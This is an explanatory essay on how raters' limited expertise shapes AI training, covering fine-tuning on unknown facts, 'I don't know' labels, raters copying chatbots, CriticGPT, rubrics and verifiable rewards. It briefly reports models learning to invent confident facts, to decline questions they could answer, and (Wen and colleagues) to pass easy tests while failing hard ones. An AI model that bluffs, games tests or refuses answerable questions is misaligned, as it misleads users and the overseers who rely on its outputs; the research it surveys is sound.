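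Surprising votes also have the largest effect on a reward model, but they can change the chatbot only through answers it writes itself. In the earlier example, 54% of raters favoured A. With moderate training pressure (β = 10), a chatbot that wrote A once in a thousand answers would afterwards write it about five times in a thousand. Imitation does not depend on what the chatbot already writes. If the prompt has only one written answer, the loss keeps falling until the chatbot gives a pH of 1.0 every time.

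A model can also learn a method from a written answer. Answer A assumes that all the acid splits into ions, and a model that learns this step could apply it to formic acid too. Editing carries a related risk, because whatever the editor leaves unchanged stays in the answer the model is trained to imitate. If an editor corrects only A's grammar, the chemistry error remains. This is why it matters whether the rater who spoke of editing chemotherapy material was producing training answers.

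A wrong answer to one of InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 written prompts would probably change the model very little. A pattern across thousands of answers is more worrying, and it can be harmful even if every answer is correct.

### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he described a language model as holding a graph of facts from its original training, which fine-tuning teaches it to use. If the graph already contains the genre of *Star Wars*, training the model to answer "sci-fi" teaches it to use the facts it has. If the graph doesn't contain *Solo*, training the model to give that title for the spin-off film about Han Solo teaches it to produce a title without having the fact. Schulman concluded that correct answers can teach a model to make things up, and that incorrect ones can teach it to withhold information.

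Suppose a chemist writes answer B, which includes a dissociation constant of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. A model that can produce this constant when asked learns to use it, but one that can't may learn only that replies about acids contain a precise-looking constant. It could then invent one when asked about a rarer acid. If the invented constant were ten times too large, the pH would come out half a unit too low, even with every later step correct.

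A rater may lack information that the model already encodes. If the rater writes that the pH is 1.0, the model learns to override its information about weak acids. If the rater instead admits "I can't work this out, please ask a chemist", the model learns to refuse a question it could have answered.

Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, described both problems earlier, with more attention to how people gather information. A chemist who remembers a constant doesn't look it up. A model that imitates the chemist won't look it up either, even if it has a search tool and doesn't know the number. It will guess as confidently as the chemist answered. A rater who has to look everything up teaches the opposite habit, and the model may search for things it already knows. Gao considers this less dangerous, since it mostly wastes effort and makes the model look less knowledgeable than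 it is. Guessing is also harder to notice, because nothing in the reply reveals it.

Checking the written answers solves only part of this problem. The project that 凤凰网 describes sent the ideal answers to other workers for review. A chemist among them would catch an incorrect pH of 1.0. But reviewers don't normally know what the model knows, so they couldn't flag a correct answer for relying on chemistry the model hasn't learned.

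*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) uses Schulman's argument to explain why companies need scoring as well as imitation. Written answers only show a model what to do. Scoring also penalizes the model's own bad answers, so a model that keeps inventing constants should eventually lose points. This works only if the scorer notices that the constants are invented. Schulman said that training on human approval relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right", and a rater who knows no chemistry may well reward the invented constant.

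Readers of Goldberg's post raised two good objections. The first was that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the model trained only on written answers made things up less often than the versions that also had RLHF. However, that test counted invented details in tasks such as summarising, where the facts are in the prompt, and Goldberg had limited the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. The second was that fine-tuning can change a model's stored facts as well as how it uses them. In that case, the model might simply learn that the film is called *Solo*, without harm.

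### Training on facts the model doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of fine-tuning a model on new facts. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that is now several generations old, and short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

To find out what the model knew, the researchers asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 was correct. They built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. All the training answers were correct, so the experiment tests the case where the writer knows more than the model.

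The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. When they continued for 50 passes, until the model had learned everything, accuracy on new test questions fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known facts learned) − 8.3 × (share of unknown facts learned)

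Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. If a tenth of the set were unknown facts and the model learned them all, its accuracy would fall by about 0.8 percentage points. The extreme case was much worse. A model trained only on unknown facts for 50 passes answered 56% of the questions it had originally known best, compared with 98% for one trained only on well-known facts.

The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a training set where half the facts were unknown. The figures below follow from their published accuracy and response rates.

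| Training answers for unknown facts | Passes | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 5–10 | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answer | 50 | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 5–10 | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The model that learned to say "I don't know" lost some correct answers but avoided most of the wrong ones. It would still score lower on a test that gives no credit for admitting ignorance. If the test deducted one point for each wrong answer, this model would score about +14 per hundred questions after the shorter training, compared with about −14 for the other model.

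A company could copy this method for short factual questions, since a program can ask the model each one 170 times. The method is harder to apply to a page-long explanation, which may combine twenty facts the model knows with two it doesn't. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta had the same concern with its Llama 3 models, so it kept the fine-tuning examples in line with what the models had already learned.

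### What a model says when it is unsure

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, responds to questions it can't answer. They proposed that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, so it learns the kind of answer such questions usually get and falls back on it when a new question is unfamiliar.

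They first tested this on multiple-choice questions, training one model on each of two datasets. In the first dataset, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the answers to familiar questions were spread the same way, but the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions spread out over all four letters, while the second's moved towards an even split between B and C.

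For trivia questions they compared three models:

- A model that trained on true answers throughout gave more and more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar.
- A model that trained on "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions said so increasingly often.
- A model that trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but not matched to what it found unfamiliar, used the phrase equally often for easy and hard questions.

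Of these tests, the one with the third model is closest to the case of a writer who can answer fewer questions than the model. If raters write "I don't know" whenever they don't know something, some of those answers will fall on questions the model can answer and others on questions it can't. The result suggests that the model would then decline some questions it could answer and make up answers to others that it couldn't. Honesty from raters is therefore not enough, because their "I don't know" answers have to match the questions the model can't answer.

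Kang and colleagues found the same kind of fallback when they used rewards instead of written answers. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3. The model guessed at unfamiliar questions if declining also scored −3, and declined to answer them if doing so scored 0. When declining scores 0, answering gives a higher average score only if the model is more than 60% likely to be right.

Reward models also fell back on default scores when statements were unfamiliar. One was trained on biographies and plot summaries from GPT-3.5, whose knowledge differed from its own, and it scored unfamiliar statements far too high. Another was trained on text from its own base model, whose statements about unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so it learned to score such statements low. Using this more cautious reward model raised the share of true statements in a chatbot's plot summaries from 54%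 to 80%, and in its biographies from 53% to 64%.

### What later experiments found

Newer models show the same loss of accuracy, but the explanation has become less certain. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. They first taught the model, mainly the small Qwen 2.5 1.5B, some of these facts so that they knew exactly which ones would be new to it during fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned it for three passes, which is closer to ordinary practice than 50.

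When every fact of one type in the training set was new to the model, such as each person's degree subject, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Accuracy on other types also fell, but less. How the new facts were grouped mattered more than how many there were. A small number did serious damage if the model saw no known facts of the same type, and much less if it did. Adding a few known facts at the end of training repaired much of the damage. A batch of specialist answers about rare acids, all new to the model, would therefore be riskier than the same answers mixed with familiar chemistry.

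*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2024 experiment on three newer open models. During fine-tuning on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, accuracy on other previously known facts rose to 93% and then fell to 78%. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

They then tested Schulman's explanation, that the model learns a general habit of answering without knowledge, against a rival one, that new facts interfere with similar facts already stored. They taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", built from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If Schulman's explanation were right, both kinds should do equal harm. But training on a million places with realistic names cut accuracy on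 real places by 39 percentage points, while a million with codes cut it by at most 4. With 10,000 places, the harm rose steadily from 2.1 points to 10.3 as the names became more like real ones.

This is strong evidence that interference causes most of the forgetting, but weaker evidence against Schulman's claim, for two reasons. A model might learn to guess only when a name looks like a code, which would leave real cities unaffected. More importantly, Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy on facts the model had known before, while Schulman was mainly concerned with questions it can't answer. On such questions, the experiments with "I don't know" still support the view that a model copies how its training answers handled unfamiliar subjects.

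If interference is the cause, companies have options besides leaving out new facts. Kaplan and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalised the model for departing from the copy's predictions. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, and the loss of old ones fell from 15 points to about 2. On 15,000 general instructions, where facts appear only incidentally, the same method cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

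These are all small open models by the standards of late 2026. The largest, which Dang and colleagues used as a check, has 32 billion parameters. A leading model has learned far more chemistry, so fewer of a chemist's answers would be new to it, and it would more often be right where the rater is wrong. The experiments provide the least evidence about that last case. Apart from the misplaced "I don't know" labels, they all used correct training answers, so none of them tested, for example, training a model on a pH of 1.0 when it would already have correctly answered 2.9.

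### When a chatbot writes the rater's answer

Some raters' work reflects a chatbot's knowledge instead of their own. After the dismissals of September 2026, one contractor on OpenAI projects told Cox that people used AI and lost their jobs for it "all the time", and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Some projects had more than ten thousand workers, according to an internal document. These are workers' impressions rather than a count, but two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about these projects said that people had been dismissed for using AI.

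The companies rely on other contractors to catch offenders. Their instructions forbid AI detection tools such as GPTZero, calling them unreliable. These reviewers may not use AI themselves either, including Grammarly and AI translation. They look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation such as too many dashes, and work finished very quickly, and they must judge the overall pattern. They are also told, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI", since that would make AI use easier to hide.

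Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it hires people for their expertise and judgement. It said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

The rules make sense, since a faulty detector could get honest people fired. But style is a poor guide to who did the thinking. A rater can get the chemistry from a chatbot and reword it, and someone who naturally writes with many dashes may be suspected of using one. Preference labels are even harder to check, because a rater who asks a chatbot whether A or B is better and then clicks B leaves no text to inspect, only a record of how long the choice took.

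In the best-known measurement of such copying, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program that recognises AI-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. According to *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets*, the study had 44 workers and used medical abstracts, so the estimate amounts to about 15 to 20 people. Chatbots also summarise easily, and the researchers warned that the rate might not apply to other tasks. The study shows that copying was already common on one task in 2023, but it can't be used to estimate the rate among the screened and monitored contractors of 2026.

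### Forbidden copying and permitted help

Companies also give raters AI tools, including models that point out possible errors. A rater might get the same chemistry from the same chatbot with or without permission, but when the company provides the tool, it knows which answers involved AI and which model was used. It can also ask for the rater's own judgement first, as in the study where specialists marked scientific claims alone before they saw an AI agent's evidence.

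The effect of secret copying on the model depends partly on which chatbot the rater used. Suppose a rater pastes in answers from the model that the company is training, and this model gives 2.9 in 60% of its replies and 1.0 in the other 40%. The pasted answers will have the same proportions, so on average the training updates cancel out and the model stays the same, without gaining any of the chemist's knowledge that the company paid for.

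Answers from a different chatbot can add knowledge, and many would now be right about acetic acid. But they also raise Schulman's problem again, because the two models know different things. Schulman expected small models that imitate ChatGPT's answers to make things up more often, and Goldberg added that they may also learn to decline questions they could answer but ChatGPT couldn't. A company that deliberately trains on another model's answers can test for both effects, but it won't think to do so if it believes people wrote the answers.

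Raters may copy from chatbots because they lack expertise, but neither Cox's reporting nor the 2023 study shows that this is the reason. A rater who knows no chemistry, has five minutes and isn't allowed to skip the acid question could reasonably expect a chatbot to do better. The dismissed contractor who explained their reasons said, "I just needed a little boost", and described feeling no joy in the work. Veselovsky and colleagues point to money, since workers who use a chatbot can finish more tasks. A company could check its own records to see whether suspected copying is more common on questions outside a rater's field. If it is just as common on questions within their field, better matching of questions to raters won't stop it.

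## Supplying the missing knowledge: specialists, AI assistance and checkable answers

A rater who secretly asks a chatbot about acetic acid is looking for knowledge the company didn't supply. The company could send the question to a chemist, give the rater an AI system that points out possible errors, or ask a chemist to write down what a correct answer contains so that other people, or a program, can check for it. These remedies differ widely in price and in the questions they suit.

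### Separate pools for science and code

The chip company NVIDIA paid for specialist raters and published its instructions to them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Scale AI supplied separate pools of raters for general, science and programming questions. Raters in the science pool needed a degree in a relevant subject, and those in the programming pool needed work experience as software engineers. Translated supplied raters for questions in languages other than English.

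Three to five people judged each pair independently and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but couldn't use a chatbot. The researchers kept the three judgments closest to one another and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. The remaining judgments agreed very well (0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), partly because the outliers had been removed.

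If the science pool isn't divided further by subject, this filter could remove the most useful label on the acid question. Suppose four engineers say that A is better and one chemist says that B is much better. The three closest judgments all come from engineers, so the filter discards the chemist's.

Raters outside the programming pool had to flag and skip any task that involved non-trivial code. Like Google's old rule, this opt-out is based on the subject, so a biologist doesn't have to guess about C++. The instructions have no equivalent for chemistry. Raters could skip tasks the model couldn't do, such as summarising a web page it couldn't open, but apart from the coding rule, they couldn't skip tasks because they lacked the expertise to judge them. They also skipped requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so we can learn little from the dataset about how specialists handle some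 of the questions where mistakes matter most.

To compare the pools, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on each, starting from the same Llama model. The last three columns show how often each reward model scored the better answer higher on two standard tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Labels used | Pairs in the dataset | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | JudgeBench, coding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
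| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% | 59.5% |
| Science | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% | 54.8% |
| All three | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% | 66.7% |

The science labels worked about as well as the general ones with roughly a quarter as many pairs. Each science label may have been more useful, or the last 10,000 general labels may have added very little. The pools also judged different questions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the raters' knowledge from the effect of the material.

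The software engineers' labels produced the worst reward model for code, only slightly better than chance. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because they had told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the tests measured only correctness. A specialist can know which program works and still choose the other one if the instructions include other criteria.

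Specialists didn't remove the advantage of length either. When both answers were short, the reward model trained on all three pools scored the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was long and the correct one was short, this fell to 59.8%.

The same Llama model scored 68.6% on JudgeBench when trained on NVIDIA's previous dataset, which had no specialist pools. That is five points lower than with the new dataset. But the new dataset is also more than four times as large and has longer conversations, so specialists can account for only part of the improvement.

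### What specialists cost and how much they cover

Published pay varies more than tenfold. GlobalLogic's raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, while Yasunaga and colleagues offered their experts $250. If three people each spend 15 minutes on an answer, it costs $12 to $16 at the first rate and $187.50 at the second. Yasunaga and colleagues also discarded 40% of the solutions their experts checked, which would raise the cost to about $312 for each one they kept. A research team can afford this for a test set of a few thousand pairs, but the expense would be hard to justify for a company that wants hundreds of thousands of labels.

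The price matters more because one expert can't cover many subjects. A doctorate certifies deep knowledge of a small area. Someone who spent five years on one family of catalysts will still remember that acetic acid is a weak acid, but may know little about how the liver breaks down drugs. This is why Yasunaga and colleagues recruited separately for each of 30 college subjects, and why doctoral candidates who tried GPQA questions outside their own fields did barely better than guessing.

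A company that hires annotators by their degrees can overpay on easy technical questions and still lack the right person for hard ones. The acid question needs a chemistry graduate at most, so paying for a doctorate would waste money. For a question about an unusual enzyme, even a doctorate might not be enough if it is in the wrong branch of chemistry.

### An AI critic for people who review code

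OpenAI tried giving its contractors an assistant called CriticGPT, which *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes as a version of GPT-4 trained to read a question and ChatGPT's answer and comment on possible errors. In one example, the user wanted a program that opened files only inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that a directory such as "/safedir2" would also pass the check. Like answer A, the program looks reasonable line by line but rests on a bad assumption.

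To train the critic, the researchers needed people who could tell a good critique from a bad one, which is hard if the reviewer hasn't found the bug. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then rated critiques of the altered program, already knowing what was wrong with it. Raters agreed less when they had no known bug to refer to, and critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse.

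The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and consult manuals, but they caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. Raters also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made itself.

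McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why people did worse, in order of importance: they wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes didn't know the subject (a particular Python library, for example), and some bugs were hard to find. The contractors could decline tasks but declined only 4%, mostly because the task was broken or wasn't in English. So people who lacked the relevant knowledge seldom opted out, possibly because they didn't notice what they were missing.

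CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also contained more false ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, the resulting critiques were much more thorough than the contractors' unaided work and about as thorough as the model's. They contained fewer false alarms than the model's critiques but more than people's. The contractors often deleted comments but added them less often, so most of the thoroughness came from the model.

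The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of "flawless" answers by a similar amount only 6% of the time.

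The critic selected which answers reviewers saw again and may have selected worse ones, so the result doesn't show that it made reviewers four times as good at finding errors. The 24% also includes critiques that reviewers accepted, some of which may have been persuasive but wrong. The other 76% includes false alarms and problems too small to matter.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time, and said the company was starting to add similar models to its labelling process. McAleese and colleagues had not tested whether labels made this way train a better chatbot, a test that would have been expensive. They warned that critic models could introduce consistent new biases into the labels.

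A good critic could greatly help a rater who knows no chemistry with the acid question. The comment "this assumes that acetic acid splits completely, but it is a weak acid" gives the rater something to look up, and a search confirms it within a minute. But a mistaken comment, such as "Answer B wrongly treats x as negligible", could be just as persuasive, because the same rater would struggle to see that the approximation is fine.

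### Dividing the work between people and AI

An AI system can also do the labelling and leave people only the comparisons it is likely to get wrong. The main appeal is lower cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that labelling a pair of summaries cost $0.06 with AI and $0.67 with a human. The human figure doesn't include the higher price of experts.

Early AI labels were poor on technical questions. In *HRLAIF* (2024), an AI system chose correctly between answers to mathematics problems only 56% of the time. Splitting the judgment into stages raised this to 80% and increased the cost by less than 10%. Models have since improved so much that these percentages are only of historical interest, but the way a model is asked to judge answers probably still matters.

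Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, looked for the best mixture of human and AI labels. They collected both kinds for the same pairs of responses and trained reward models on many mixtures. They used the results to build a model that predicts, from features of the pairs, how well a new mixture will work. The mixtures they chose with this model produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on moderately complex prompts, possibly because the human raters didn't know the answers to the most complex ones either.

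*RLTHF* (2025) starts by having an AI label every pair. It trains a reward model on those labels, uses the model to find groups of pairs that the AI probably mislabelled, and sends only those to people. The researchers tested it on Anthropic's conversations and on summaries, neither of which is mainly technical. It could fail on the acid question if the AI labeller regularly preferred answers like A. The reward model would learn the same preference, so the pair would look easy and no chemist would see it.

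The economics of asking a chemist are simple if the company knows how reliable the AI is. Suppose that the AI's label is right 95% of the time, and that a chemist is always right and costs $62.50 for 15 minutes. Asking the chemist is worthwhile if a wrong label does more than

$62.50 / 0.05 = $1,250

of damage. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the figure drops to about $156.

In practice, the company has to find out how reliable the AI is, and that takes the same chemist's time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) analyses this problem for experts with limited capacity. The system can learn how far to trust the AI's answers at each level of confidence only by sending some of them to an expert. Each one lengthens the queue, and the result comes back late. If a chemist checked 100 AI labels and found five mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The check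 would take 25 hours, cost $6,250, and cover only chemistry.

### People with tools

Skywork AI combined people and AI on a much larger scale. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with 40 million existing preference pairs, most of unknown quality. People verified a small part of the data in eight rounds. After each round, the researchers trained a reward model, found the verified pairs it got wrong and looked for similar pairs in the unverified data. AI judges then labelled those similar pairs, guided by examples of human decisions on similar questions.

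For each pair, the people in this project had notes that an AI system had written on what kind of task it was, what users would want from an answer and how to judge that particular case. They had to check facts with a search engine, and they had an AI run any code. They could consult chatbots, but the rules strictly prohibited relying on them completely, and a person made the final decision.

Liu and colleagues measured how much the help mattered by having the same people label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions:

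| What people had | Average score of the resulting reward model |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| The AI-written notes as well | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search and AI tools | 74.2 |

People who saw only the two answers, like most raters in the 2022 projects, improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while people who also had notes and tools improved it by 3.2. In another comparison, filtering by AI judges alone added 0.1 points and human checking added 2.3. So people contributed something that the AI judges of the time couldn't, but only when they had notes and tools.

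The experiment can't show which change caused the gains, because search, chatbots and stricter rules were introduced together. The three sets of pairs also differed slightly in quality, enough to change the score by up to 0.6 points. That is more than the first gain in the table, but too little to explain the last one.

For the acid question, the notes might include "check whether the answer treats acetic acid as a weak acid". A rater with a search engine could do this without any training in chemistry. This supplies the missing fact more cheaply than hiring a chemist, as long as the system that writes the notes gets it right.

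The later stage of the project is riskier because no person was involved in labelling the tens of millions of remaining pairs. If the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's existing label, the researchers could keep the pair without having an AI judge check it again. If that model had learned to score answers like A highly, an old label favouring A could therefore be kept without review. The researchers also trained a separate reward model only on labels that people had verified and used it to screen some pairs, which helps if those labels include enough chemistry.

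### AI systems as expert annotators

If an AI system knows more chemistry than the rater, a company might have the AI judge the answers instead. How well this works depends on the kind of judgment. Liu and colleagues collected scores on JudgeBench, which uses questions with objectively correct answers, including scores for two OpenAI models that are now old. GPT-4o picked the better answer 59.8% of the time, while o3-mini, a smaller model that reasons at length before answering, did so 86.2% of the time and got every coding pair right.

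In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found less progress on labels that depend on professional conventions. They gave six leading models 200 texts from each of five datasets, along with the instructions that specialists in finance, law and biomedicine had followed. Models that answered without first reasoning at length matched the experts' labels 64% to 69% of the time on average. Agreement ranged from 43–47% on one legal dataset to about 84–87% on another. Reasoning models did slightly better, but the difference was rarely statistically significant.

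A plausible explanation is that a model can check its own chemistry by working the problem twice, but can't work out by reasoning how a group of lawyers agreed to use a category. The study had no new human annotators, so it doesn't show whether a different group of experts would have matched the original labels any better. Its models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do much better.

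Letting three models discuss their labels raised accuracy, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its labels even when the others were right. Discussion could also do little to correct the labels when all three models started out wrong.

Agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked models whether summaries were faithful to the articles they came from. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, but each matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time. An older model trained specifically for this task matched those labels more closely, but it had learned from the same group's labels, so it may have picked up the raters' habits as well as their standards.

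The same problem arises when people defer to an AI assistant. Suppose that three raters each judge correctly 80% of the time, independently. They are unanimous in

0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52

of cases, and their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Now give all three the same AI assistant, which is also right 80% of the time, and suppose that they always follow it. They become unanimous every time, while their accuracy falls to 80%. A manager who watches agreement would think that quality had improved enormously.

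Few raters would defer this completely. CriticGPT's users deleted many of its comments, and the specialists in DeepFact usually kept a correct answer when the AI disagreed, but those people were reviewing carefully. A rater with five minutes and no knowledge of chemistry has little basis for overruling an assistant, and good reason to follow one that is usually right. A company can measure deference by planting false critiques among the real ones, just as it plants gold questions.

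### Letting others apply a specialist's knowledge

A rubric uses a specialist differently. The specialist doesn't judge the answers but lists what a good one must contain, and somebody else checks the list. For the acid question, a chemist might write:

- Gives a final pH of 2.9, to one decimal place (5 points)
- Doesn't assume that all the acid splits into ions (3 points)
- States the dissociation constant it uses (1 point)
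- Explains the steps so that a beginner can follow (1 point)

The score is points earned divided by points available. Answer A gets 1 out of 10 for its clear explanation, and B gets at least 9. A person who knows no chemistry can check the first item in seconds and the third nearly as fast. The second takes more care, so it would help if the chemist added what the mistake looks like.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses scores of this kind to train a chatbot directly. A rubric with several criteria can reward different qualities to different degrees. A right-or-wrong check is a special case in which the only criterion is "matches the known answer".

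Rubrics cost much less per judgment than specialist labels because they can be reused. A specialist's preference between two answers covers only that pair, while a rubric applies to every answer the chatbot gives to the question during training. If a chemist who earns $250 an hour spends half an hour writing a rubric, and an AI system uses it to grade 1,000 answers, the chemist's time costs 12.5 cents per answer.

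For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for judging replies in 5,000 conversations about health. A reply can gain points for, say, telling the user to seek emergency care, and lose them for harmful or unnecessary content. An AI model does the grading. HealthBench is a test, but a company could write rubrics for training in the same way.

A rubric covers only what its writer thought of. If the chemist had forgotten the second item above, an answer that reached 2.9 through two errors that cancelled out would get full marks. Training makes such gaps worse because it reinforces whatever scores well. An AI grader can also misread an answer. A generalist writing a rubric for the acid question might list "shows every step" and "gives a definite value", and answer A satisfies both.

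### Answers that a program can check

A program can grade some answers without a rubric. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the chatbot attempts a problem many times, and a program scores each correct result 1 and each wrong one 0. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to use the methods that led to correct results. Tone and length don't affect the score, so an incorrect pH of 1.0 gets 0 however well the answer is written.

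A chemist can also supply many answers at once with a program that solves the weak-acid equation, which can produce correct values for thousands of acids and concentrations. But the chemist has to specify when the equation applies, because it ignores the hydrogen ions that water itself supplies. At a concentration of 10⁻⁸ moles per litre, the program would give an acid solution an alkaline pH of 8. It would then mark the true value, just under 7, as wrong.

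Computer programs can be checked less completely, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. Wen and colleagues' model, for example, learned to pass easy tests while failing harder ones.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case, because a proof checker needs no answer key. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof was 17 million lines long, and the community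 certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

No panel of raters could have judged those 17 million lines, and no specialist knew the proof in advance. The same kind of check can serve as a training reward, so a model can improve at mathematics beyond the level of anyone available to grade it. A mathematician still has to make sure that the formal statement means what people think it means, but this is far easier than reading the proof.

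A check on the final answer can miss bad reasoning. All the solutions that Yasunaga and colleagues threw out had reached the correct answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes work that adds criteria against spurious steps in mathematics. It also describes a project that used checkable answers for problems with a definite solution and rubrics for open-ended questions, and got better results than with either alone. For pH problems, a program could check the number while a chemist's rubric covers the method.

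### Questions without an answer key

Many technical questions have no result to check. The answer to "Can I leave vinegar in my kettle overnight?" depends on the kettle, the strength of the vinegar and how much damage the owner will tolerate. The only way to test a plan for an experiment is to run the experiment, which may take months. A generalist with a rubric can see whether the plan includes a control group, but it usually takes someone who has done similar work to judge whether it is the right one.

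Clinical judgment is harder to reduce to a list, because two good doctors may recommend different treatments for the same patient, and the right choice can depend on what the patient wants. HealthBench can reward a reply for asking about symptoms or warning of a danger, but it is less suited to cases where physicians disagree about what to recommend.

An answer can also be correct but useless because the user asked the wrong question. Suppose the person asking about acetic acid plans to mix it with an equal concentration of sodium acetate, a common way to keep a solution's pH steady. The mixture's pH will be about 4.7. A program that checks for 2.9 gives B full marks and no marks to a reply that first asks what the solution is for, though an experienced chemist might prefer that reply if the conversation hinted at the mixture.

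Ordinary preference labels make the most sense for explanations. Lambert lists "Which explanation is clearer?" among the questions that suit such labels, and a beginner is well placed to answer it. But the beginner should choose only between explanations that a person or an automated check has already found to be correct.

### What laboratories do in 2026

AI laboratories still pay people to judge answers, as Project Lily shows, and they book raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Specialists also write ideal answers and rubrics. This evidence is not enough to determine how many preference labels on technical questions are used to train a leading model, or whether that number is rising or falling.

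Checkable answers have probably taken over much of the work in mathematics and programming, because they are cheap and don't reward bluffing. This is inferred from the published research and from what models can now do, since the companies have not documented it in detail. The companies still hire specialists, which suggests that they find human knowledge worth paying for in some areas. Wang and colleagues made the same argument in 2025, pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring human specialists despite having the strongest models.

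The hardest case is a subject where the model is already better than any expert the company can hire. Most methods for combining people and AI treat the expert as the final authority. *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, for instance, uses the expert's completed reviews as the correct answers. Based on the GPQA figures, a model that disagreed with a specialist would be right about four times in five, so a company that always sided with the specialist would add errors.

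McAleese and colleagues argued in 2024 that typical people could no longer consistently evaluate models' output without help. Their method partly gets around this problem, because someone who inserts an error knows it is there, even if they could never have found it themselves. Inserted errors can test both raters and AI critics, but they may differ from the mistakes models make on their own.

A company can also ask people to check sources or run tests, instead of asking them which answer seems right. OpenAI began adding AI critics to its labelling process in 2024, but in 2026 it still banned some contractors from using any AI. It hasn't published which technical questions people label with an AI critic, which they label without one, and which they no longer label.
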